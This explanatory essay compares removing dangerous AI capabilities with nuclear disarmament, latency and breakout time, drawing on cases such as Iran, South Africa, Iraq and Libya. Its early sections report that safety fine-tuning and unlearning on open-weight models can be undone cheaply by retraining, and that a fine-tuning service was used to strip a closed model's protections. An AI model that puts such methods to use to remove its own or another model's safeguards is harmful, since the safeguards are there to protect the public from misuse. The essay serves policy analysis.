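# Removing dangerous AI capabilities versus removing the capacity to regain them

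## What is the difference between removing a capability and removing the capacity to regain it?

A capability is something a system or state can do now, whether or not it chooses to. Latent capacity is the means to acquire or regain a capability it lacks. Arms control specialists have long had to distinguish the two, because a country that gives up its nuclear weapons usually keeps much of what it used to build them. The same problem has arisen in artificial intelligence. Developers try to remove dangerous capabilities from their models, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and some proposals would halt the development of more capable models altogether. Either measure can work at first and still leave the capability easy to acquire or regain.

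The United States has dismantled many nuclear warheads. The Department of Energy considers a warhead dismantled once workers have separated its high explosives from its nuclear material, according to *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo 2011), a study for the Swiss foreign ministry. The weapon can then no longer explode, but its parts survive. Pantex (2024), the Texas plant that does the work, reports taking apart thousands of weapons since 1991 and placing their pits, the plutonium cores that start the chain reaction, in interim storage. *Plutonium Pit Production*, a Union of Concerned Scientists report that opposes making new pits, puts the number of surplus pits in the thousands. The enriched uranium goes to a site in Tennessee. It is stored there until the navy uses it as reactor fuel, the weapons complex reuses it in other warheads, or the government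 disposes of it as surplus, according to a fact sheet from around 2012 by the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US stockpile. The designers remain as well. Cliff and colleagues quote an Obama administration policy review saying the country would need a "highly skilled workforce" of weapon designers and engineers "even in a world with complete nuclear disarmament".

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse questions about growing dangerous pathogens. The underlying capabilities stay in the model, as *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), a study from the AI company Reflection, notes, and someone with direct access to the model can remove the refusals with a small amount of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier description of this effect by Jain and colleagues (2023), who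 say that further training tends to put a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, which gives the illusion that the ability itself has changed.

### What an AI model consists of

A language model is a network of simple computing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, recorded as a learned number called a weight. The weights are stored in a large computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further.

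Training sets the weights in stages. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it acquires its broad base of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the usual word for both such computing work and the chips that supply it. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Safety fine-tuning uses examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

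Altering a model costs far less than creating one, so a person who could never afford to make a model may well be able to change one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on graded access to AI, describes an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used less than $200 of compute to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that Meta had released for download.

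Whether that person gets the chance depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) remarks that such models come with "no undo button". The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor users' questions and the model's answers, add filters, alter the model overnight or withdraw it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the filters off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, and nobody can monitor all the copies from one place.

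### What a capability is rebuilt from

The ingredients of a nuclear warhead are material, facilities, designs and skilled people. The material is weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and Cliff and colleagues call it "almost a truism" that acquiring it is the hardest part of making a bomb. The facilities include plants that produce the material, shape it into pits and assemble the weapon. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) adds the missiles and aircraft that carry a warhead, though almost all of these can also carry conventional weapons, so they tend to outlast any disarmament.

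The effect of removing one ingredient depends on what else the state still has. Closing a plutonium plant does little if the state already has a large stock of plutonium, and a state with a store of intact pits can do without a pit factory. Cliff and colleagues examine several such combinations and conclude that it is most effective to destroy both the existing material and the plants that could make more, because the rest of the weapons complex then has no material to use.

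A government can burn documents but cannot remove what its engineers know, although that knowledge does fade. Some of it is tacit, like the skill a machinist learns on the job and cannot fully write down, and it disappears with the last generation to practise it unless somebody trains successors. Manufacturing capacity can lapse too. NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* acknowledges that for nearly three decades the United States could not produce plutonium pits in the quantities its stockpile required, and that it now has to restore the ability. The country lost this ability even though it never gave up its weapons and always had the designs and plutonium.

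For an AI model, the list is weights, chips, data, methods and skilled people. The weights are the closest to a finished product, much as an intact pit is for a warhead. The measures that developers and governments discuss act on different parts of the list.

| Measure | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety fine-tuning | The weights, so that the model refuses certain requests | The knowledge behind the refusals; chips, data, methods and people |
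| Machine unlearning | The weights, so that the model loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest | Everything else the model learned, and often traces of the target; chips, data, methods and people |
| Deletion | Every copy of the weights within the developer's reach | Copies elsewhere; chips, data, methods and people |
| Pause in development | New training runs and, under some proposals, chips | Existing weights, data, methods and people |

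None of the four affects every ingredient. Even deletion, which looks the most drastic, achieves little if a copy of the weights survives, just as closing a plutonium plant achieves little if a stockpile remains.

Researchers who work on unlearning have begun to distinguish between capability and latent capacity in their own terms. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) separates retrospective unlearning, which removes a capability the model already has, from preemptive unlearning, which prepares a model before release so that a forbidden capability is hard to add through later fine-tuning. A model could pass every test of retrospective unlearning and still readily learn the forbidden capability when fine-tuned.

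### Three routes back

Reconstitution means regaining a capability after it has been removed. An AI capability can be regained by retraining the altered model, supplying the missing knowledge from outside, or building a new model.

Retraining needs the weights, some relevant data and usually modest compute. Most experiments test this way of regaining a capability, and so far it has mostly worked. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) write in *DETER* that unlearning applied after pretraining "can be rapidly undone". Proud and Fram tried a range of existing methods on models of up to 8 billion weights, using harmless subjects, such as geography facts and a programming language, in place of dangerous material. No method achieved all three goals of removing its target, withstanding attack and sparing neighbouring skills.

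Supplying the knowledge from outside requires no access to the weights. A user can paste a document into the conversation, and many AI products already search the web. This helps when the model lacks facts but can still reason about them. It probably helps less when the model has lost a skill, such as writing working programs, because a skill takes practice and a document only describes it.

Building a new model uses everything in the list except the old weights. This possibility limits what all the other measures can achieve. Proud and Fram concede that no change to a model's weights makes recovery impossible, since anyone with enough compute can train a model from scratch. The New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* makes the same point about bombs, and adds that rebuilding would be "vastly easier that second time", because everyone now knows that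 bombs are possible and many people understand the basics. Sometimes people who want a capability back need only wait for someone else to release a model that has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best models by around three months on average.

The routes open to someone depend on their access to the model. An ordinary user of a closed model can do little more than bring in outside information, unless the developer also sells fine-tuning as a service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections, and judges the problem far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, once weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can retrain them freely. That includes anyone who has downloaded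 an open-weight model, but with a closed model it would take a thief or an insider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

A developer that kept a copy of the model from before the safety training still has the capability. If it deleted every copy, it still employs the people who made the model. A state can pay for a new model or turn to the developers on its territory. The same removal can therefore be effective against one party and ineffective against another. For example, refusal training on a closed model holds back much of the public but does not restrain the company that applied it.

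### Judging a removal by the time, cost and visibility of undoing it

Someone could undo almost any removal, so asking whether one is permanent is not very informative. Nuclear analysts recognized this some time ago. Mayhew and colleagues write that, on a purely technical basis, truly irreversible nuclear disarmament does not exist, and they count this among the few points on which experts largely agree. Cliff and colleagues therefore treat irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty. At the lowest level, a state dismantles its warheads and stops making material for new ones. At the second level, it destroys the pits. At the third, it destroys its whole stock of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium, and inspectors watch the remaining facilities. At the fourth, it gives up the plants that could replace the stock. At the highest level, it has no nuclear facilities left, not even power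 reactors.

International nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency may stop tracking nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable", which can depend on economics as well as physics. Mayhew and colleagues report that attempts to set fixed technical criteria for this failed because waste comes in too many forms and concentrations. Attempts to certify an AI model as safely unlearned with a single threshold may run into a similar problem.

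A 2018 paper from an international partnership on disarmament verification, summarised by Mayhew and colleagues, lists four criteria: the cost, difficulty and time of reconstitution, and the likelihood that others would detect it. Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) use nearly the same criteria in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*. Their example is a stock of highly enriched uranium. Diluting the uranium or shipping it abroad is harder to reverse than locking it in a storeroom under seal, although in either case the state doesn't have the material to hand. They also argue that modest measures add up, because a state that has to reverse several at once gives observers more chances to notice.

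These criteria, reduced to time, effort and visibility, carry over to AI fairly well. Analysts of Iran's programme express time as breakout time, the estimated time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and some AI proposals borrow the term. Glarou and Jaggi measure effort by how much medical text a model must train on before it predicts such text as well as a model trained with none of it withheld. For Proud and Fram, the practical goal is to make recovery as hard as possible without destroying useful related skills. Preserving those skills is much of the difficulty, since a developer could always prevent recovery by ruining the model.

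Experts disagree about how hard it should be to reverse nuclear disarmament. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that disarmed states should keep the ability to rearm, because each would then know that the others could quickly follow if it cheated. The US National Academy of Sciences answered that permitted weapons work would help hide forbidden work, and that states poised to rearm might race to do so in a crisis. Cliff and colleagues present both positions without choosing between them. The dispute is over whether states would detect a rival's preparations early enough to respond.

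Visibility is also the least settled of the three measures. Cliff and colleagues want to keep it separate from irreversibility because inspectors can detect rearmament, and perhaps deter it, but cannot stop it by themselves, and detection achieves little without penalties. Muti and colleagues see a closer link, because a state confident of catching cheats early has less reason to keep something in reserve and so may agree to deeper cuts. In AI, some ways of regaining a capability are much easier to detect than others. Someone can retrain a downloaded model on private or rented machines without having to tell anyone. Training a leading model from scratch occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, which gives observers much more to detect.

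## How do analysts measure a state's distance from a nuclear weapon?

Governments were already measuring this distance as a length of time when only one country had the bomb. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The only physicist among them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs.

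Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected relying on inspectors to enforce a ban on atomic weapons. Civilian and weapons programmes follow the same path for much of the way, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of legal plants. One large uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They proposed instead that an international authority own every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to plutonium production. If anyone else then opened a uranium mine, that would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for.

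*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also called for danger signals that would "flash early enough" for other nations to respond. The authority could not hold its plants by force against the country they stood in, so the plan had to allow for a seizure. The report estimates that a state would need a year or more after seizing the plants to make enough weapons to influence a war. To protect that margin, the consultants wanted the authority to keep stocks small, store them as far as possible in forms unsuitable for bombs, and spread its plants among countries so that a seizure gave nobody a head start. Acheson's committee also judged that the information other governments would need to assess the plan might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five.

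The Soviet Union blocked a later version of the plan. Enrichment and plutonium plants stayed mostly under national control, and analysts have since had to work out how close each owner is to having a bomb.

### Counting the states that could build one

Nuclear latency is a state's ability to build nuclear weapons from the technology, material and skills it already has. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) accepts that latency is real but calls it a "somewhat slippery" concept. Published counts of latent states reflect this, ranging from 34 to as many as 69. Several scholars scored countries on general industrial capacity, such as steel and nitric acid output and the supply of chemists and engineers. On one such index, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all got the top score for 2001, although they had only research reactors and could not make the material for a bomb.

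Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) instead count enrichment and reprocessing plants. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either kind can serve a power industry or a bomb programme. They searched public records on all 69 countries that had built a research reactor, and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants, built between 1939 and 2012. The number in operation peaked in 1987, at 99 plants in 22 countries. A separate release by Fuhrmann, *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253 plants.

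By this standard, 31 countries have been able to make bomb material, and ten of them went on to build weapons. Twenty-one of the 31 built at least one plant in secret, so the list may be missing some. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 latent states. Ten acquired weapons, seventeen others had a weapons programme at some point, and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one. Their statistical analysis suggests that rivalries and alliances explain why states acquire these plants better than energy needs do.

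A country needs only one working plant, of any size, to be on the list of 31. Yugoslavia, which could reprocess only small amounts of plutonium in a laboratory, therefore counts the same as Japan, which has industrial plants. Matthew Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms*, distinguishes partial latency, producing grams of material in a laboratory, from full latency, being able to produce enough for at least one bomb. According to a review by Lodgaard, a Norwegian researcher, thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency and another ten built nuclear weapons. More than half of the states that stopped short of a weapon would therefore have needed a bigger plant to make one.

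Full latency still covers a wide range of times to build a weapon. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the book, Fuhrmann cites a 1999 estimate by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could have a crude device within a year. He notes that some analysts consider two years more reasonable, while others say less than six months. They disagree even though Japan's plants are open to inspectors and unusually well known.

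### Does latency deter an attack or invite one?

Schell's proposal that disarmed states should keep the ability to rearm depends on latency having some deterrent effect. If it does, states also have a good reason to keep their latent capacity when they give up weapons.

Fuhrmann describes three ways the ability to build a bomb could help a state deter others. A state can threaten to build one if others mistreat it, as a Yugoslav general did in 1977 when he told foreign governments that whether his country armed depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". A state can also count on enemies to fear a delayed attack, because a long war would give it time to build a weapon and use it. Or it can be so close to having a bomb that others can't be sure it doesn't already have one. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might already have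 a device. Iraq didn't have one, but it had started a crash programme to build one.

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested the general claim with data on pairs of states from 1945 to 2000, looking at how often one started a militarised dispute with the other. A dispute was nearly 40 percent less likely when the target was a latent state. They call this evidence preliminary and say they cannot tell whether latency causes the difference. They also found that latent states started more disputes, but this result disappeared once they accounted for which states were actively pursuing weapons.

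Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, examined a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded nearly the opposite, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They thought critics had less reason to fear that the 2015 nuclear deal, which left Iran with some enrichment, would strengthen Iran, because its latency was more likely to damage its economy and security than to help either. Two years later they wrote more cautiously that the deterrent benefits "may be overstated" and that settling the matter would take more research.

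Fuhrmann now thinks that enrichment and reprocessing plants can both deter adversaries and provoke them, and that the state's apparent intentions decide which effect prevails. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) summarises 20 case studies and a set of statistical models. States that had these plants and showed restraint faced fewer crises, and their adversaries were less likely to arm. When leaders were committed to building the bomb, the plants gave less reliable protection and brought a risk of preventive strikes and arms races. Tristan Volpe argues that getting too close to a bomb is itself the problem, because the state can no longer convince anyone that it will stop. Fuhrmann disagrees and argues that being closer to a bomb strengthens deterrence, provided the state can still reassure others. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence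 Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) adds that the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable.

Iran's case counts against the claim that being close to a nuclear weapon protects a state from attack. Its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that once Iran mastered the production of nuclear fuel, attacking it would be "foolhardy". In April 2025 Fuhrmann observed that Iran had the technology, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb, which encouraged calls for preventive action. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear facilities that June. One case cannot settle a statistical dispute, but this one fits Mehta and Whitlark's account and Fuhrmann's conditional version of that claim better than Rafsanjani's prediction.

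### How breakout time works

Lists of plants are too coarse for negotiating with a particular country. For Iran, officials relied on breakout time, which measures only how long it would take to produce the uranium for a first bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is enough for one device.

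Breakout time is the enrichment work still needed, divided by the rate at which the state's known centrifuges can do it. Centrifuges spin uranium in gas form at high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. The remaining work depends on the size of the state's uranium stock and how far it has already been enriched, while the rate depends on how many centrifuges the state has and how efficient they are. A state can therefore shorten its breakout time either by enriching its existing stock further or by installing more or better centrifuges.

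The percentage of uranium-235 in enriched uranium can understate how close the material is to weapons-grade. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235, some research reactors use uranium at 20 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, explains that turning uranium at 20 or 60 percent into weapons-grade material takes relatively little additional effort.

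### The estimates for Iran

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer monitoring in return for economic relief. The official American estimates of Iran's breakout time before, during and after the period of compliance come from the 2026 briefing and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*.

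| When | Who made the estimate | Time to produce enough material for one bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the deal | US officials | Two to three months |
| While Iran complied | US officials | At least one year |
| March 2022 | A State Department official | As little as one week |
| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably less than one week |

The one-year margin came from limits on both parts of the calculation. The deal restricted the enrichment capacity of Iran's declared plants so that the work would go slowly. It also limited the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, so that a lot of work would remain. Restrictions on where Iran could enrich uranium and what research it could do on better centrifuges kept it from getting around these limits. Together, these measures were supposed to keep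 the margin at a year or more for at least ten years. The limits on capacity and the stockpile would begin to expire in January 2026, and breakout time would then start to fall.

It fell much earlier. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran was exceeding one limit after another. By the spring of 2025, Iran had exceeded the limits on installed centrifuges, on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stock, and on the number of sites where it enriched uranium.

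Iran could have reversed most of this by diluting the uranium or shipping it abroad, and by removing the extra centrifuges. But State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran had gone back to the original limits, its breakout time would have grown but stayed below a year. It would have stayed shorter because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, pointed out that without that practice Iran would probably have used less efficient ones for a breakout attempt. *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names a second source of knowledge, the production of 60 percent uranium, which began in April 2021. The original limits had kept breakout time at a year when Iran lacked this experience, so negotiators would presumably have had to ask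 for stricter limits to get the same result in 2022.

### What breakout time leaves out

Besides producing weapons-grade uranium, a state that wants a bomb must turn the uranium into metal, shape it, and build an explosive assembly to set it off. The IAEA's reports indicate that Iran had neither a workable design nor a suitable detonation system. When the negotiations ended in 2015, US intelligence agencies thought these other steps would take Iran a year. They assumed Iran could do them while it was producing the uranium, so the slower of the two jobs would determine when Iran could have its first bomb.

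This means that a longer breakout time does not always put a bomb further away. By the table's figures, Iran needed two to three months for the material and a year for everything else before the deal, so it was about a year from a bomb. Under the deal it needed a year for each, and was still about a year away. In April 2022, a month after the State Department official had put the material at as little as one week, another message from the department put the remaining steps at approximately a year. Breakout time had gone from months to a year to a week, while the official estimate for the rest of the work had not changed. The deal's one-year breakout time therefore did less to delay the first bomb than its supporters' emphasis on it might suggest. It mainly meant that Iran would have to start on the material early, at plants that inspectors were watching.

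Estimates of the remaining steps are also less certain than estimates of the material, because they depend on what Iranian scientists know. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions. Even a one-year estimate covers only a device that Iran could test. These estimates do not include the further work of fitting a device to a missile, which was the aim of the weapons programme that Iran halted in 2003.

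Breakout time also covers only the machines that analysts know about. The US government thought Iran more likely to produce bomb material at secret plants, since the IAEA would almost certainly notice an attempt at the declared ones. The one-year estimate was therefore for the route that the government considered less likely. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret production. But in February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the extra monitoring that the deal had required, so outsiders had less reason to assume they knew about every site. The published estimate was falling towards a week at the same time.

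Breakout time does not measure a state's intentions. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week, while a public US intelligence assessment stated that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon", and both could be true. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all have large enrichment or reprocessing plants, but few governments worry about how quickly those three countries could make a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta think outsiders may never be certain of a state's intentions, which can change after it has built the plants.

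Breakout time also doesn't show how many bombs could follow the first. The consultants of 1946 had asked how long a state would need to make enough weapons to affect a war, which is a more demanding test than whether it has enough uranium for one bomb. According to the office that coordinates US intelligence, by November 2024 Iran's stock would have been enough for "more than a dozen" weapons if Iran had enriched it further. A breakout time of one week could describe either that stock or one large enough for only one weapon.

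Published estimates have differed even on the part that the measure covers. Before the deal, the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, calculated that Iran might need as little as 1.0 to 1.6 months, about half the official figure, as IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month* reported. The institute assumed the most favourable conditions for Iran, including the use of its entire stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, so some of the gap may come from the choice of scenario rather than disagreement about the centrifuges. The official wording varies too. "As little as one week" describes the fastest case, while "probably less than one week" is closer to a best guess, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

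### Why negotiators used it anyway

Defenders of breakout time can accept nearly all of this. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the concept was "a useful metric to help quantify" what American negotiators wanted and gave them a way to structure talks about technical limits on enrichment. It was also unclassified, so officials could discuss it with Congress and foreign governments without revealing what they knew about Iranian weapon designers.

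Their stronger argument is that inspectors can see and interrupt production of the material better than any other step. Enrichment needs uranium, which the IAEA tracks, and centrifuges in buildings that its inspectors visit. A small team can do much of a weapon's design work in ordinary offices and workshops, and inspectors have no routine way of finding it. But the design is useless without the material, so a limit on enrichment holds back the whole project, including the parts that nobody can observe. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* describes how the deal's supporters presented the twelve months as a buffer in which other countries could respond to any move towards a bomb. Critics complained that the deal achieved "only" twelve months, and only for its first decade.

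The buffer argument is convincing for declared plants, where inspectors would detect a breakout early and a year would leave time for diplomacy, sanctions or force. It weakens as the breakout time shrinks. If a breakout took only a week, inspectors might still detect it, but governments would have very little time to respond. For secret plants, the argument depends on finding them, and limits on declared centrifuges do little to help with that. US and IAEA officials said both before and after the deal took effect that they were confident they could detect an attempt at either kind of site. If they were wrong about secret sites, Iran's true breakout time could have been shorter than a year even while it kept to every limit at its declared plants.

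## What remains after a nuclear programme is given up or destroyed?

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six bombs and parts for a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to end the programme. Over the next two years, workers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the design documents. The government also closed the enrichment plant that had supplied the uranium. In July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

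The IAEA's inspectors had to check South Africa's disarmament after it was over. They compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium the country had declared, and concluded that the two were consistent.

South Africa gave up its enrichment plant but kept the uranium, although Cliff and colleagues recommend giving up both. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2015 that the country still had about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had turned down repeated American requests to give it up. Some of the expertise survived too, and the government did not fully control it. In 2004 South African police found equipment for a centrifuge plant in a factory south of Johannesburg, packed for shipment to Libya. Several of the men involved had worked for the old enrichment programme or supplied it.

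### Iraq after 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered an unwilling Iraq to surrender its nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors found far more of it than American planners had known about when choosing bombing targets. Over the next few years the inspectors demolished the main bomb-design site, destroyed enrichment equipment and sent the last of the weapons-usable uranium abroad. By 1997 they could find no sign that Iraq still had the physical means to make a significant amount of bomb material.

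In Iraq, documents and people remained. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the country's centrifuge project, buried drawings and sample parts in his garden. He handed them to American officials in 2003, and they were still usable after twelve years underground.

Iraq's nuclear team had not lasted as well. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to look for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Saddam Hussein had valued the programme's talent highly but that "the intellectual capital decayed in the succeeding years". It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the programme. Yet in October 2002 most US intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq was rebuilding it. The agencies knew what Iraq had once been able to do but had no good way to tell how much of that ability it had lost.

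### Libya after 2003

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear programme, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. It had bought most of the programme from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had helped build his country's bomb. The purchases included centrifuges, uranium and documents on bomb design, and much of the equipment had never been unpacked. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried the documents and about 25 tonnes of equipment to Tennessee. Libya also sent the highly enriched fuel from its research reactor to Russia, finishing in 2009.

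Libyan officials told the IAEA that nobody in the country had been competent to assess the design documents, and that they would have had to ask the supplier for help. Removing the equipment therefore removed nearly all of Libya's latent capacity. Libya kept a stock of natural uranium, but could not use it in a bomb without enriching it. This was the most complete of the four removals, mainly because Libya had bought a programme without first training people to run it.

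### Iran since June 2025

Because Iran had spent decades training engineers and making its own centrifuges, much more could survive an attack. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report to its governing board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), they also affected four other declared sites that held nuclear material, as well as a reactor under construction, but thirteen declared facilities were unaffected.

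Nobody outside Iran can say what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that on the day the bombing started Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, out of a total enriched stock of nearly ten tonnes. The agency says it cannot give the stock's current size, composition or location, though news reports still quote the 440.9 kilograms as if it were current. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kilograms of the 60 percent material may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow. Nobody has independently confirmed this estimate.

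The IAEA also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is making more, because inspectors lost access in February 2021 to the workshops that make and test them. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing stopped them. That November, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

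Murphy reports that in the quarter before the board's November meeting, Iran let inspectors visit only the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States is threatening to attack again, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Western governments reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspections. Whoever is right, Iran would now need longer to resume enrichment, and outsiders would find its progress much harder to monitor. Judging the strikes only by the delay they caused would miss this second effect.

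Estimates of the delay have differed since the first week. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) covered a leaked American assessment that the White House press secretary called "flat-out wrong". The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026, cites anonymous sources for later US intelligence estimates.

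| When | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Early US intelligence assessment | Programme set back a few months |
| June 2025 | John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| June 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Ability to develop weapons set back many years |
| June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, director general of the IAEA | Some enrichment could resume within months |
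| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | Programme set back one to two years |
| After the June 2025 strikes, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | About nine months to a year to build a bomb, compared with three to six months before |

The governments that carried out the strikes gave the longest estimates of the delay, which is a reason for some caution. But the estimates also measure different things. Ratcliffe was describing large plants, Grossi was describing a limited return to enrichment, and the intelligence agencies were describing the whole path to a first bomb. Iran could need years to rebuild its plants but less time to make a bomb, because it had already done most of the enrichment work on the 60 percent material.

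A second war made little difference to the American estimate. The United States and Israel began attacking again on 28 February 2026. Israel hit some important nuclear facilities, but American forces concentrated on conventional military targets. According to the Miami Herald, the former intelligence official Eric Brewer told Reuters that Iran "still possesses all of its nuclear material, as far as we know", probably in sites too deep for American bombs. In *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), Ephraim Asculai, a veteran of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, says the strikes delayed Iran significantly but left it the resources to rebuild. Former security officials interviewed for Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) list those resources as highly enriched uranium, advanced centrifuges and expertise.

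Expertise is the hardest of these to assess. Israel killed a number of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and the intelligence estimates may not fully reflect the loss. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that he thought everyone agreed "knowledge can't be bombed," but that "know-how certainly can be destroyed." He said the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended.

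### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Sociologists have studied Albright's distinction for decades. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. They call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, and so store and copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as the machinist's skill, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be.

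In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A state that wanted them back would have the designs on paper, but its work would be more like reinventing the bomb than copying it. This loss of knowledge might begin well before disarmament, since a test ban would already deprive young designers of practice. They made the case to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, published on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

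Their main evidence was interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. Designers told them that computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, so somebody had to judge how far to trust the results. Newcomers developed that judgement over years, by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results.

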